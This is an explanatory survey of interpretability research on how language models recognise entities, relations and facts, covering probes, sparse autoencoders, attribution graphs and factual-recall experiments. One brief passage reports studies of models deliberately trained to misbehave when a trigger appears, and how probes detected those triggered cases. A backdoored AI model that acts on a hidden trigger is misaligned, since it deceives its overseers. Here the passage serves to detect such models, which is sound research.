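# Entity and relation recognition inside language models

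## What does it mean to say that a model recognises entities, relations, topics or intent?

Entity recognition, relation extraction, topic classification and intent detection are standard tasks in natural language processing, the field of building programs that handle human language. Entity recognition finds the people, places, organisations, works and things that a text mentions. Relation extraction identifies the links between them, such as "capital of". Topic classification sorts texts by subject, and intent detection classifies what a user wants from a message. Engineers traditionally built a separate program for each task. A large language model such as Claude or GPT handles requests that seem to call for all of these tasks, without a separate program for any of them. People commonly describe such a model in the same terms, saying that it extracts the entities from a question, identifies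 the relation and detects the user's intent before it answers.

Taken literally, the statement that a model recognises entities, relations, topics or intent is a testable claim about what happens inside the model. It can be true in a weak sense and false in a stronger one. An ordinary extraction program is a useful comparison because the claim is true of it in the strongest sense.

### A program that writes its labels down

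Given the question "What currency is used in Japan?", a conventional question-answering program runs several components, and each of them returns a value:

| Component | Output |
|---|---|
| Entity recogniser | "Japan" (word 6), type: country |
| Relation classifier | currency of |
| Topic classifier | economics |
| Intent classifier | request for a fact |

The entity recogniser has two jobs, which Popovič and Färber (2024) call mention detection and entity typing in *Embedded Named Entity Recognition using Probing Classifiers*. Mention detection finds mentions, the stretches of text that refer to entities, and entity typing assigns each mention a category. Programs usually do both at once by labelling every token (a word or a fragment of a word). The first token of a mention gets the label B, any later tokens in it get I, and all other tokens get O. In the currency question, "Japan" gets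 a B with the type "country" attached, and the other words and the question mark get O.

The program can use these values to write the question as an incomplete triple of subject, relation and object, (Japan, currency, ?), look it up in a database and return "yen". A programmer can print every value along the way. If the program goes wrong because the entity recogniser mistook Japan for the English pop group of that name and returned "musical group", the mistake is visible in a known variable. The database lookup uses only these values, so we know without an experiment that the program uses its labels.

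Extraction programs differ from language models in that a designer fixed a list of categories in advance and built an output that must choose from it. They need not use hand-written rules. The best entity recognisers are neural networks, mostly language models with extra training.

### The same sentence in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer first splits the question into tokens, perhaps "What", "currency", "is", "used", "in", "Japan" and "?". It replaces each token with a list of numbers learned in training (4,096 numbers per token in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta). The lists then pass through a stack of layers. A hidden state is the list at one token position after one layer. This field studies what hidden states contain.

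Each layer makes two additions to the hidden states it receives. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, and leaving out some rescaling steps, layer $\ell$ computes

$$h' = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h' + \text{MLP}(h').$$

Attention (Attn) moves information between positions. At each position, it computes weights over the available positions and adds a weighted mixture of their contents. This is how information about "currency" can reach the position of "Japan". The feed-forward part (MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each position separately.

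In models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. The hidden state at "currency" therefore contains nothing about Japan, while the one at the question mark can combine both. Popovič and Färber give the example "Harry Potter is a book title". The model computes its hidden states for "Harry Potter" before it reaches "book title", so a classifier that reads those states may well label the name as a person. An extraction program that waits for the full sentence avoids this problem.

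After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix to get one score for every token in its vocabulary. It converts the scores to probabilities, the software picks a token, and the process repeats with that token added to the text.

No step in this sequence requires a label. Between input and output, the network only transforms lists of numbers, and the one discrete choice it must make is the next token. Basic training scores the model on that choice alone. Separating countries from pop groups might help it predict the next word, so training could produce hidden states that keep them apart. But the model could also arrive at "yen" through a direct association with "currency" and "Japan", without anything that resembles an entity type or a relation. The network's design permits either, so finding out which one a model uses requires measurement.

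### How researchers look for categories

The most common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from hidden states. To test for "country", they might record the hidden state at the last token of several hundred country names and several hundred company names, then fit weights $W$ and $b$ so that $\text{softmax}(Wh + b)$ gives the right label, leaving the model unchanged. If the probe also correctly labels names that were not in its training data, the property is decodable at that layer and position. Popovič and Färber used this method to build a working entity recogniser. On a standard benchmark, their probes on three older language models had F1 scores of 84 to 85%, against 94.6% for a dedicated system. F1 is a measure that penalises both missed entities and false alarms. In this setup, the probe assigns the label from a list its designers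 supplied.

A probe can detect only the categories researchers choose to test for. Other methods search the hidden states for categories without specifying them in advance. Single neurons are poor units for this search because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of hidden states that are active when some recognisable property is present. If $\phi$ is a "country" direction and $h$ is the hidden state at a word, the product $\phi^\top h$ should be large at "Japan" and small at "used". Barez and colleagues call a direction a feature only if strengthening or weakening it also changes what the model does.

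A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few features, $h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is its strength, and nearly all the strengths are zero. Its dictionary of features may hold tens of thousands or more. For the hidden state at "Japan", the autoencoder might return a strong feature for countries and a weaker one for East Asia. People name the features after looking through the texts on which each one is active, so a name is an interpretation and can be wrong.

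*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs to study how features affect one another. An attribution graph shows the features that contributed to one particular answer and the influences between them. To draw these graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model of the time, the researchers replaced its feed-forward parts with a substitute built from 30 million features. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from these, together with features for "capital", to features that promote the word "Austin". Because the graph describes the substitute, it gives only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

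They tested the hypothesis with interventions, which change the model's hidden states while it runs. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". Interventions include deleting a direction, copying part of a hidden state from another input (patching), and adding a chosen direction $v$ to the hidden state $h$ at a chosen strength $\alpha$, giving $h + \alpha v$ (steering).

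### An extraction program inside BERT?

The best-known early attempt to find classical NLP tasks inside a language model relied on probes alone. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) studied BERT, a transformer released by Google in 2018 that reads a whole sentence in both directions and fills in missing words. They trained probes for eight labelling tasks, including entity types and relations. For each task, they gave the probe the first layer's output, then the output of the first two layers, and so on through all 24, and noted where its accuracy rose.

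On average, parts of speech became readable earliest, followed by phrase structure, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Engineers had arranged their separate programs in much the same order. Entities and relations fitted this order less well than the title suggests. A probe could label many entities correctly from the first layer, but harder cases became readable only over many later layers, and relations became readable gradually across almost the whole network.

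The order also broke down in individual sentences. In one about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probe labelled "toronto" as a place at the early layers. At later layers, once the probe could also detect that Toronto was the thing being smoked, the label changed to an organisation, the team. *What's so special about BERT's layers? (2020)* found roughly the same order in a Dutch model and a multilingual one, but its closer analysis of parts of speech weakened the case for a neat sequence. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs (2026)* reports that newer models partly confirm the order, with syntax coming before meaning.

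Tenney and colleagues warned that "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used", and they did not conclude that BERT had learned to work as an extraction program.

### Three separate claims

That warning separates two things that the word "recognises" runs together, and everyday talk about models usually adds another. Someone who reports that a model recognised Japan as a country may have in mind any of these:

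1. The category is decodable. A probe can read "country" from the hidden state.
2. The model uses it. The answer depends on that information and would change if the information changed.
3. The answer that results is correct. Japan's currency is in fact the yen.

A probe that succeeds on new examples and beats sensible baselines is evidence that a category is decodable. Showing that the model uses the category requires an intervention. Changing the category inside the model should change the output in the way the category predicts, and an arbitrary change of similar size should not. Checking whether the model's answer is correct requires comparing it with the facts. Measuring hidden states cannot replace that comparison, because a model can process a false belief about Japan as smoothly as a true one.

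A probe can decode information that a model apparently does not use, as Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) found in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a probe on BERT's hidden states, deleted the direction it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from what was left. With the words visible in the input, BERT normally got 94.0% right. Deleting the information about entity types cut this to 83.1%, whereas deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 92.6%, so BERT was making some use of the entity information. Deleting the information about where phrases begin did not reduce accuracy, although a probe had identified phrase beginnings with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing. When they hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's training, deleting the information about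 phrase boundaries reduced accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points.

A probe can also decode the right category from a model's activations when the model answers wrongly. In "John promised Mary to leave", John is the one who is to leave, though Mary is the nearer noun. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, asked models who leaves in sentences like this and trained probes on the same items. In the most extreme case, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, the probe identified the right person 90% of the time, while the model answered correctly 25% of the time, well below chance. A 14-billion-parameter version chose the right paraphrase in 58% of such cases, while a probe reached 100%. The benchmark has only 48 sentences, and the probe scores are inflated because they come from whichever layer worked best, but that selection is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

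The Dallas experiment covers the remaining combinations. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California inside the model, it used California as expected and so answered the original question incorrectly. They also found that some of the push towards "Austin" bypassed Texas through a shortcut alongside the two-step route. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the model used the same categories a person would.

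Philosophers have made a similar distinction. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that a pattern of activity in a network represents a property when it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property, meaning that it can be wrong in a particular case. In Harding's toy example, a model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because its internal state marks "waltzes" as a verb. *Representation in large language models (2025)* keeps similar conditions on information and use but drops misrepresentation, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation by themselves explain nothing. The idea is still useful for factual errors. A model may give the wrong currency because it mistook Japan for something else, or because it identified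 the country correctly but had false information about it, and these faults need different repairs.

### Why a successful probe can mislead

Even the weakest claim, decodability, is easy to get wrong, partly because the probe is also trained. Given enough examples, it may learn the task itself, using the hidden states only to tell words apart.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can do by memorising. They probed ELMo, a language model older than BERT, for parts of speech. They then built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the tags were random, a probe could learn them only by memorising. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, while a probe with one extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The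 larger probe was slightly more accurate on real parts of speech, but it did almost as well on random tags. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two scores selectivity (26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one). Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, treats selectivity as one of the main answers to the problem of memorisation.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure (2020)* objects that each word always has the same tag in the control task, whereas real tags depend on context ("love" can be a noun or a verb). The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it a rather different problem from the one it is supposed to match. This objection weakens the exact subtraction of control accuracy from real-task accuracy more than it weakens the general lesson about large probes.

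A more basic worry is that a linear probe can read almost any smooth property from a network with enough random features, as Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) point out in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* In their simulation, they fed two hidden quantities through an untrained network, and a linear readout recovered them almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide. Hidden states in language models contain thousands of numbers. The experiments covered only simulations and vision models, so it is unclear how much the problem affects language models, but the mathematics is not specific to vision. An easy precaution is to run the probe on a randomly initialised copy of the model as well.

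The model computes its hidden states from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about the sentence's topic than the sentence does. But a probe can show that the model has made this information easy to extract. Some researchers therefore score a probe by how simple it can be and still succeed, as well as by how often it is right.

Surface wording is the other major source of false confidence in probe results. A probe for economic topics may only be detecting the traces that words like "currency" and "bank" leave in hidden states. The standard check is a bag-of-words baseline, a classifier whose only input is which words occur in the text. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model represents anything beyond vocabulary.

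Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, applied this check and similar ones to probes for harmful requests. The main test set contains pairs such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?", so alarming words appear in both benign and harmful requests, and each probe was tested on types of prompt that were not in its training data. The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC, a score for how well a signal separates two classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. On prompts from other sources, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29 to 42% of benign requests that sounded harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect whether a request appears harmful. In an earlier study of malicious requests, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that word counts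 did as well as probes.

*Structured but Silent (2026)* uses probes on hidden states to predict what kind of capability a query requires, with labels on three scales, and includes queries worded to deceive. On ordinary queries, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B got all the labels right 94% of the time, compared with 83% for a bag-of-words classifier. On 220 deceptively worded queries, the figures fell to 60% and 39%. The hidden states evidently held information that word counts missed, but the probe's drop in accuracy suggests that a good part of its 94% had depended on wording too.

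Testing on held-out wordings serves the same purpose and is less artificial. If a probe for the currency relation is trained on "What currency is used in Japan?" and similar questions, the test should include something like "What do people pay with in Tokyo?". If the test only swaps in new countries, the probe could pass by detecting the template.

### Practice now

Researchers developed these controls between 2019 and 2022 using BERT and its contemporaries, which were far smaller than today's models and not built for conversation. The specific findings are dated, but the methods are still in use. The main change is that researchers now conclude little from a probe alone. Barez and colleagues recommend that a probing study report control-task baselines, use the simplest adequate probe, show results for all layers as well as the best one, repeat the work with different random seeds and data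 splits, and follow up with an intervention. They consider probes a good source of hypotheses, but not proof that a model uses the information a probe finds.

*Causal Tongue-Tie (2026)* illustrates this in a single study. It asks models whether one thing causes another, then asks the same question with cause and effect reversed. Each question and its reversal are kept together in either the training data or the test data, so the probe is never tested on the reversal of a question it was trained on. The experimenters also train a second probe on shuffled labels. They then delete the direction that the first probe found and check whether the model still distinguishes the paired questions internally.

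Interventions have also become finer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to break down a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly they affected the model's own choice between "True" and "False". Only twelve features were in the top hundred of both lists. Removing 16 shared features flipped 13% of the model's answers, and removing larger shared sets flipped up to 27%. Removing 16 features that mattered only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The gap was smaller on held-out data, 12% against 8.5%, and the study covers one model on one task. Still, most of the features that aligned best with the probe were not among those that most affected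 the answer, even though earlier work had shown that the probe's direction affects the model's behaviour.

A probe used as an alarm only has to go off at the right time, whether or not the model itself uses the signal the probe detects. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and others (2024) on models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. A simple probe detected the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99.

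Researchers usually test whether a model uses a category by deleting the direction that a probe has found for it and checking whether the output changes. This test is better at confirming use than at ruling it out. Deleting a direction can leave traces of the property behind or damage neighbouring properties, so researchers need to compare any change in the output with the effect of deleting random directions. If the output stays the same, the model may still be using the information, because a large network can hold it in several places and the probe may have found only one.

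## How does a model turn word fragments into a recognised person, place or thing?

A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, keeps frequent words whole and cuts rarer ones into fragments that need not mean anything. "Japan" is usually a single token, so a model starts with one list of numbers for the whole name, but most names are split into several tokens. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which becomes "n", "ort", "he" and "astern" in Llama-2-7b. "Mandelbrot" can become "Mand", "el", "bro" and "t", and the final "t" by itself does not indicate that the name refers to a mathematician.

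The model therefore has to assemble a name before it can treat it as an entity, a process researchers call detokenisation. In a model that reads from left to right, the obvious place for this is the last token of the name, because it is the only one of the name's tokens whose hidden state can draw on all the pieces. At "Space" in "Space Needle", the model cannot yet distinguish the Seattle tower from the film *Space Jam* or a space station. Part of a name is sometimes enough, though, as "The Eiff" may be for identifying the Eiffel Tower.

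### The last token comes to stand for the whole

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested this on ordinary English words that Llama-2-7b splits into several tokens. They made nonwords by shuffling the fragments of real words, then trained a classifier to distinguish them from real words using the hidden state at the last token. Its accuracy was 89% at layer 13. Using the second-to-last token of longer words, it reached only 61%, so the difference emerges mostly once the word is complete.

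They then took the hidden state at a word's last token and inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word twice. The new prompt contained no other information about the word. With hidden states from the best layers (5 to 7 of 32), the model wrote out all the original fragments in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, no layer worked. The model may not treat those words as units, or it may spread the information over several positions.

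Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to identify a token and the ones just before it from the hidden state at that token's position. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy dropped sharply within the first layers, even for the token at that position. It did not drop this way at "Star". The researchers suggest that the model overwrites the fragments with a representation of the whole name. The drop needs some explanation because it is so specific to the ends of names and words, though a failed linear probe does not prove that the information is gone.

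However, this pattern is a poor way to detect names. In a scan of Wikipedia articles using Llama-2-7b, 44.9% of the sequences recovered were multi-token words or names, and the scan missed nearly all the others in the text. For Llama-3-8b, the share was 5%.

### How the fragments combine

Part of the mechanism is visible in a model's weights before it reads any text. An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which computes its own weights over earlier positions. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, one term in the first layer's attention score between the current token $i$ and an earlier token $j$ is, leaving out some scaling,

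$$e_i W_h e_j^\top,$$

where $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the lists of numbers the model starts with for the two tokens, and $W_h$ is a matrix belonging to head $h$. Anyone with the weights can compute this term for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, did so and found a head for which the tokens that score highest with "Jackson" are "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Other terms in the score favour nearby positions. Between them, they direct attention from a surname to a plausible first name just before it.

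Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used patching to study how Llama-2-7b combines fragments into a word. They artificially split words that the model normally reads as one token, then measured how similar the hidden state at the last fragment was to the intact word's hidden state near the end of the network. Some splits came much closer than others. "po" + "or" gave a similarity of 0.91 to "poor", while "err" + "or" gave only 0.48 to "error".

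Both words end in "or", so any difference between them has to come from the earlier fragment. When the experimenters copied the attention output at "or" in the second layer (layer 1, counting from zero) from a successful word into a failed one, the result moved on average 53% of the way towards the successful word. They also used pairs that share their beginning, such as "folder" and "food", both split after "fo". For these pairs, copying the attention output moved the result by 1%, and copying the feed-forward output moved it by 53%. Attention brings in information about the earlier fragment, and the feed-forward part combines it with the current fragment.

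All twelve models tested showed the same division of labour. Models that encode the relative distance between tokens, as Llama does, needed one to five layers to combine the fragments, while older designs that encode absolute positions needed five to ten. In longer words, the middle fragments pass information along. Even words split into six tokens were largely combined by layer 6 of 32 in Llama-2-7b.

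Researchers disagree about how to describe the feed-forward step. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieval from an inner lexicon. Busigin and Pinter gradually increased the feed-forward output from zero to full strength, saw the result improve smoothly, and concluded that the step is not a discrete lookup. That conclusion seems too strong, because a retrieved entry would also have a gradual effect if its strength were increased gradually. The disagreement may be small, since Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft" and allow a word to be stored in several layers.

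A larger gap is that Busigin and Pinter's method needs a single-token version of each word for comparison. "Mandelbrot" has no such version, so the method cannot be applied to it, and we don't yet know whether the same two steps assemble real multi-token names.

### Writing a name back out

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, worked with real names, from a standard collection of news text. With the tokenizer of the Pythia models, 87% of these names have two or more tokens. Their method, which they call the Entity Lens, asks whether a model can regenerate a whole name from one hidden state:

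1. Run the model on a sentence and save the hidden state at the last token of a name, at a chosen layer.
2. Feed that list of numbers back into the same model at the input, as though it were a token.
3. Add a task vector, a second list of numbers that acts as an instruction to write out the name. The researchers train one task vector per layer and leave the model itself unchanged.
4. Let the model generate text, and count a success only if it matches the original name exactly.

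With hidden states from the middle layers, the best models succeeded on up to 65% of names. When the researchers repeated the training with random three-token sequences instead of names, Phi-2, a small open model from Microsoft, reached only 9%. So the last token of a name holds far more information about the tokens before it than the last token of arbitrary text does.

Many of the failures are near misses. "Rangoon" came back as "Yangon", the city's current name, and "Alba Berlin", a basketball club, came back as "Berlin". The exact-match rule counts both as errors, although the first arguably identifies the right entity. Others name a clearly wrong but similar person, such as "Carlo Mazzone" for "Roberto Mancini", both from Italian football.

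Success at recovering a name from the hidden state of its last token depended more on how often the name occurs in training text than on how many tokens it has. For rare names, the last token generally does not hold the full name. When the original text was also available, Phi-2 reproduced 93% of names, including ones it could not produce from the hidden state alone. It does this by copying, which is how a model can handle a name that never appeared in its training text. To copy correctly, it must find where the name begins, which is half of entity recognition. On random three-token sequences it reached only 19%, even though it just had to copy the last three tokens. Morand and colleagues take this as evidence of specialised mechanisms for names, but it may also be that one learned vector is a poor way to convey "copy three tokens".

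The researchers could construct artificial lists of numbers that made the model write almost any name they wanted, so rare names are not limited by a lack of room in the hidden state. Some of the missing information is at the other tokens of the name, since averaging the hidden states over all of them improved the success rate.

Applying the lens to every word of a sentence roughly shows which entities are active where. In "The City of Lights iconic landmark", it returned "Paris" at "Lights" in the later layers and "Eiffel Tower" at "landmark" in the last layer. In a sentence about the mathematicians Gaston Julia and Mandelbrot, it correctly returned "Mandelbrot" at "the latter". But the lens could have copied the name from the text, and it also returned "Mandelbrot" at several neighbouring words, so this is little evidence that the model had resolved what "the latter" refers to.

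### Shared names and multiple names

A name can refer to several entities, so regenerating "Georgia" does not show whether the model has identified the country or the American state. An entity can also have several names. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models handle these two problems, which it calls ambiguity and variability. In its data, "Oxford" refers to the city 26 times, the university 13 times, and a town in Mississippi and a parliamentary constituency 6 times each. The rugby team Māori All Blacks also appears as "NZ Maori" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby".

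They collected hidden states for mentions of 7,877 entities in about 165,000 sentences. If the model identifies entities well, mentions of the same entity should lie close together and apart from the rest. For each entity $e$, let $X_e$ be the set of hidden states for its mentions, and let $C_e$ be the set of hidden states, from any entity, that lie nearer to the average of $X_e$ than to any other entity's average. Then

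$$\text{purity}(e) = \frac{\max_{e'} |C_e \cap X_{e'}|}{|C_e|}, \qquad \text{inverse purity}(e) = \frac{|C_e \cap X_e|}{|X_e|}.$$

Suppose the data contain ten mentions of Barack Obama, and twelve hidden states lie nearest to the average for his mentions. Nine of the states in this cluster come from mentions of him and three from mentions of Michelle Obama, so purity is 9/12, or 0.75. Inverse purity is 9/10, or 0.9, because one of his ten mentions falls outside the cluster. The F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.82.

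The researchers plotted this score against how ambiguous or variable the names were and took the area under the curve. Across five models (GPT-2, three Llama models and Mistral 7B), the area was about 0.8 to 0.9 for ambiguity and 0.66 to 0.8 for variability. In Llama-2 7B, the figure for ambiguity rose from 0.38 at the input, where the two Georgias are mixed together, to 0.87 at layer 8, where they are clearly separate. Entities with very dissimilar names, such as the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also called Taugrés, remain hard, with an F1 score of about 0.5 in the same model.

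An entity's identity takes up little of the hidden state. When researchers compressed Llama-2 7B's hidden state from 4,096 numbers to 20, the F1 score fell by only 3%, to 0.90. The score peaked about a fifth of the way through the network, which fits with the model assembling words from fragments in its early layers.

Two features of the set-up favour high scores. First, the compression method uses the entity labels to choose its 20 dimensions, so it is partly a trained probe. The researchers did not apply it to the random vectors used as one baseline, but they did apply it to FastText, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector. FastText still scored well below the language models, so the main finding holds. Second, the researchers fed in every sentence twice and used the second mention, so the model could draw on words that follow the name.

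Models can also give different answers about the same organisation depending on which of its names is used. Sakata and colleagues had Llama-2 7B complete statements about when organisations were founded and where they are headquartered, using different names for each organisation. The most common answer made up 71% of responses when an organisation's names were similar to each other, and 39% when they differed widely.

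*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the pattern on a larger scale, with 13 models and nearly 16,000 pairs of names. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when he was referred to by his pseudonym, Jack Back. Sometimes the less standard name worked better. The model gave the wrong sport for José García Castro, but correctly answered football when he was called "Pepillo II". Changes of spelling or punctuation disrupted the answers least, and initialisms such as "NYT" were especially difficult.

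The model does partly connect an entity's different names, though. Accuracy under one name tended to be higher when the entity's names combined appeared more often in the training data, even after controlling for how often that one name appeared. Larger models were more consistent in several of the families tested, so today's much larger ones probably make fewer of these errors. We also can't tell from wrong answers alone whether a model failed to identify the entity or failed to retrieve the fact about it.

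### EMBER: an entity recogniser built from probes

EMBER, the recogniser that Popovič and Färber built from probes, has to find the names itself, whereas the clustering study took them as given. EMBER works in three steps.

EMBER recognises names using two classifiers. The first takes the hidden state at each token, from one layer, and predicts a type such as person, place or event. Used alone, it reached an F1 score of only 71% on validation data from CoNLL-2003, a benchmark of news text, because it often gave different labels to tokens of the same name. The second classifier takes the attention weights for each pair of positions, from all heads in all layers (1,200 numbers in GPT-2 XL), and predicts whether the pair marks the beginning and end of one name. EMBER then applies the type predicted at the last token to the whole name, a step called label propagation. With all three steps, the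 validation score rose to 90%.

The last step is necessary for names such as "New York Film Festival". When the model has read only "New York", the correct label is place. At "Festival", the hidden state can reflect the whole phrase, and the type classifier changes the label to event. EMBER then relabels "New York" as part of the event, although the hidden states at those two words have not changed. The end of a name is also uncertain while the model is reading it, so the boundary classifier uses attention from the token after the name, and its output is always one token late.

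On test data, the gap between EMBER and dedicated systems is smallest on news text:

| Benchmark | EMBER with GPT-2 XL (F1) | Dedicated system (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 (news) | 85.1% | 94.6% |
| OntoNotes 5 (longer list of types) | 79.3% | 91.9% |
| BC5CDR (chemicals and diseases) | 75.1% | 91.9% |
| WNUT 2017 (new and rare names) | 35.4% | 60.5% |

Most of the loss in performance comes from finding names. When the correct boundaries were supplied, the last token's hidden state was enough to predict a name's type with an F1 score of 95.5% on CoNLL-2003 and 92.7% on OntoNotes 5. For the film title "The Irishman", EMBER predicted the right type but discarded it because the boundary classifier had missed the name. Boundaries were also harder to find in text that GPT-2 XL had generated itself, until the researchers retrained the boundary classifier on such text.

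Unlike linear probes, these classifiers each have an extra layer of 4,096 units, which is large enough to learn part of the task itself. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks exposed this problem. EMBER's scores are therefore good evidence that the information is present, but weaker evidence that it is there in a simple form. EMBER also slows text generation by only about 1%, compared with 44% for running a separate recogniser after every token.

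### Which studies tested use

An entity's type and, for reasonably common names, its identity can be decoded from the last token at roughly the accuracies above. Feucht and colleagues and Popovič and Färber only read hidden states and attention weights. Morand and colleagues fed hidden states back into the model and showed that it can turn them into names when a trained vector prompts it to. This does not show that the model relies on those states in normal operation.

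Kaplan and colleagues tested most directly whether a model uses the name it assembles from fragments. They split country names in two and asked Llama-2-7b for each country's capital, which it got right 88% of the time. They then removed the feed-forward outputs that matched the intact country name, which occurred in only about 5% of layers. Accuracy fell to 41%, compared with 74% when they removed the same number of feed-forward outputs at random, so the assembled name matters to the answer. But these were single-token names split artificially, like Busigin and Pinter's words.

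The best evidence for names in ordinary text comes from another experiment by Sakata and colleagues. They patched the hidden state for a mention of San Diego, for example, into a question that asked Llama-2 13B whether "X" referred to San Diego or San Francisco. With hidden states from early layers, the model chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did somewhat better on entities that formed cleaner clusters, but the correlation was only 0.18, so how neatly researchers can separate two entities is a weak predictor of how well the model will tell them apart.

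## How does a model get from an entity and a question to an answer?

Given the words "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a language model continues with "basketball", although the prompt doesn't mention his sport. This is parametric recall, in which the model produces a fact from what training left in its weights. Combining the tokens of the name gives the model a hidden state at "Jordan" that represents the person. The model still has to determine which fact about him completes the sentence and get the right word to the last position, where it predicts the next token.

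Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, gives an idealised walk-through of this example. Combined with the experiments described below, it runs as follows:

1. At "Jordan", the model combines the two parts of the name into a feature for the person.
2. Feed-forward parts at the same token add attributes of that person, such as basketball and the Chicago Bulls. The model has not yet read the question, so it retrieves many attributes at once.
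3. At the final token, "of", attention gathers information about the relation from "plays the sport of".
4. In later layers, attention at "of" draws on the enriched hidden state at "Jordan" and brings over "basketball".

The second step is where stored knowledge enters. A feed-forward part consists of two matrices with a simple non-linear function between them. The first matrix detects patterns, such as "Michael" together with "Jordan". The second produces the output

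$$\sum_i a_i w_i,$$

where $a_i$ is how strongly pattern $i$ is active and $w_i$ is a list of numbers fixed in training. If the row for Michael Jordan points partly in the "basketball" direction, then detecting him adds some "basketball" to the hidden state. The model retrieves false associations in exactly the same way.

### The experiments behind this account

The first step towards this picture came from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran GPT-2 XL three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model answered "Seattle" normally, and they saved its hidden states. In the second, they added random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", which usually spoiled the answer. The third run had the same noise, but they restored one hidden state $h$ to its saved value. The effect of that state is

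$$P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise}, h \text{ restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise}).$$

Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state at the subject's last token, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring a feed-forward output recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for an attention output. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

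Meng and colleagues then tried to change a fact by editing one feed-forward layer. They treated the layer's second matrix as a lookup table, in which the subject's last token supplies the key. For the Space Needle, they searched for an output that would make the model say "Paris", then altered the matrix so that the key would produce that output while other entries changed as little as possible. In a test on 10,000 facts, such edits made the model give the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary training of one layer did so 99.6% of the time, so a successful edit is little evidence of where the original fact was stored.

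Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how information reaches the last position in the prompt. They took about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 XL answered correctly, and a similar number for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They then blocked the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%, while blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35 to 45%, in earlier layers. So information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject.

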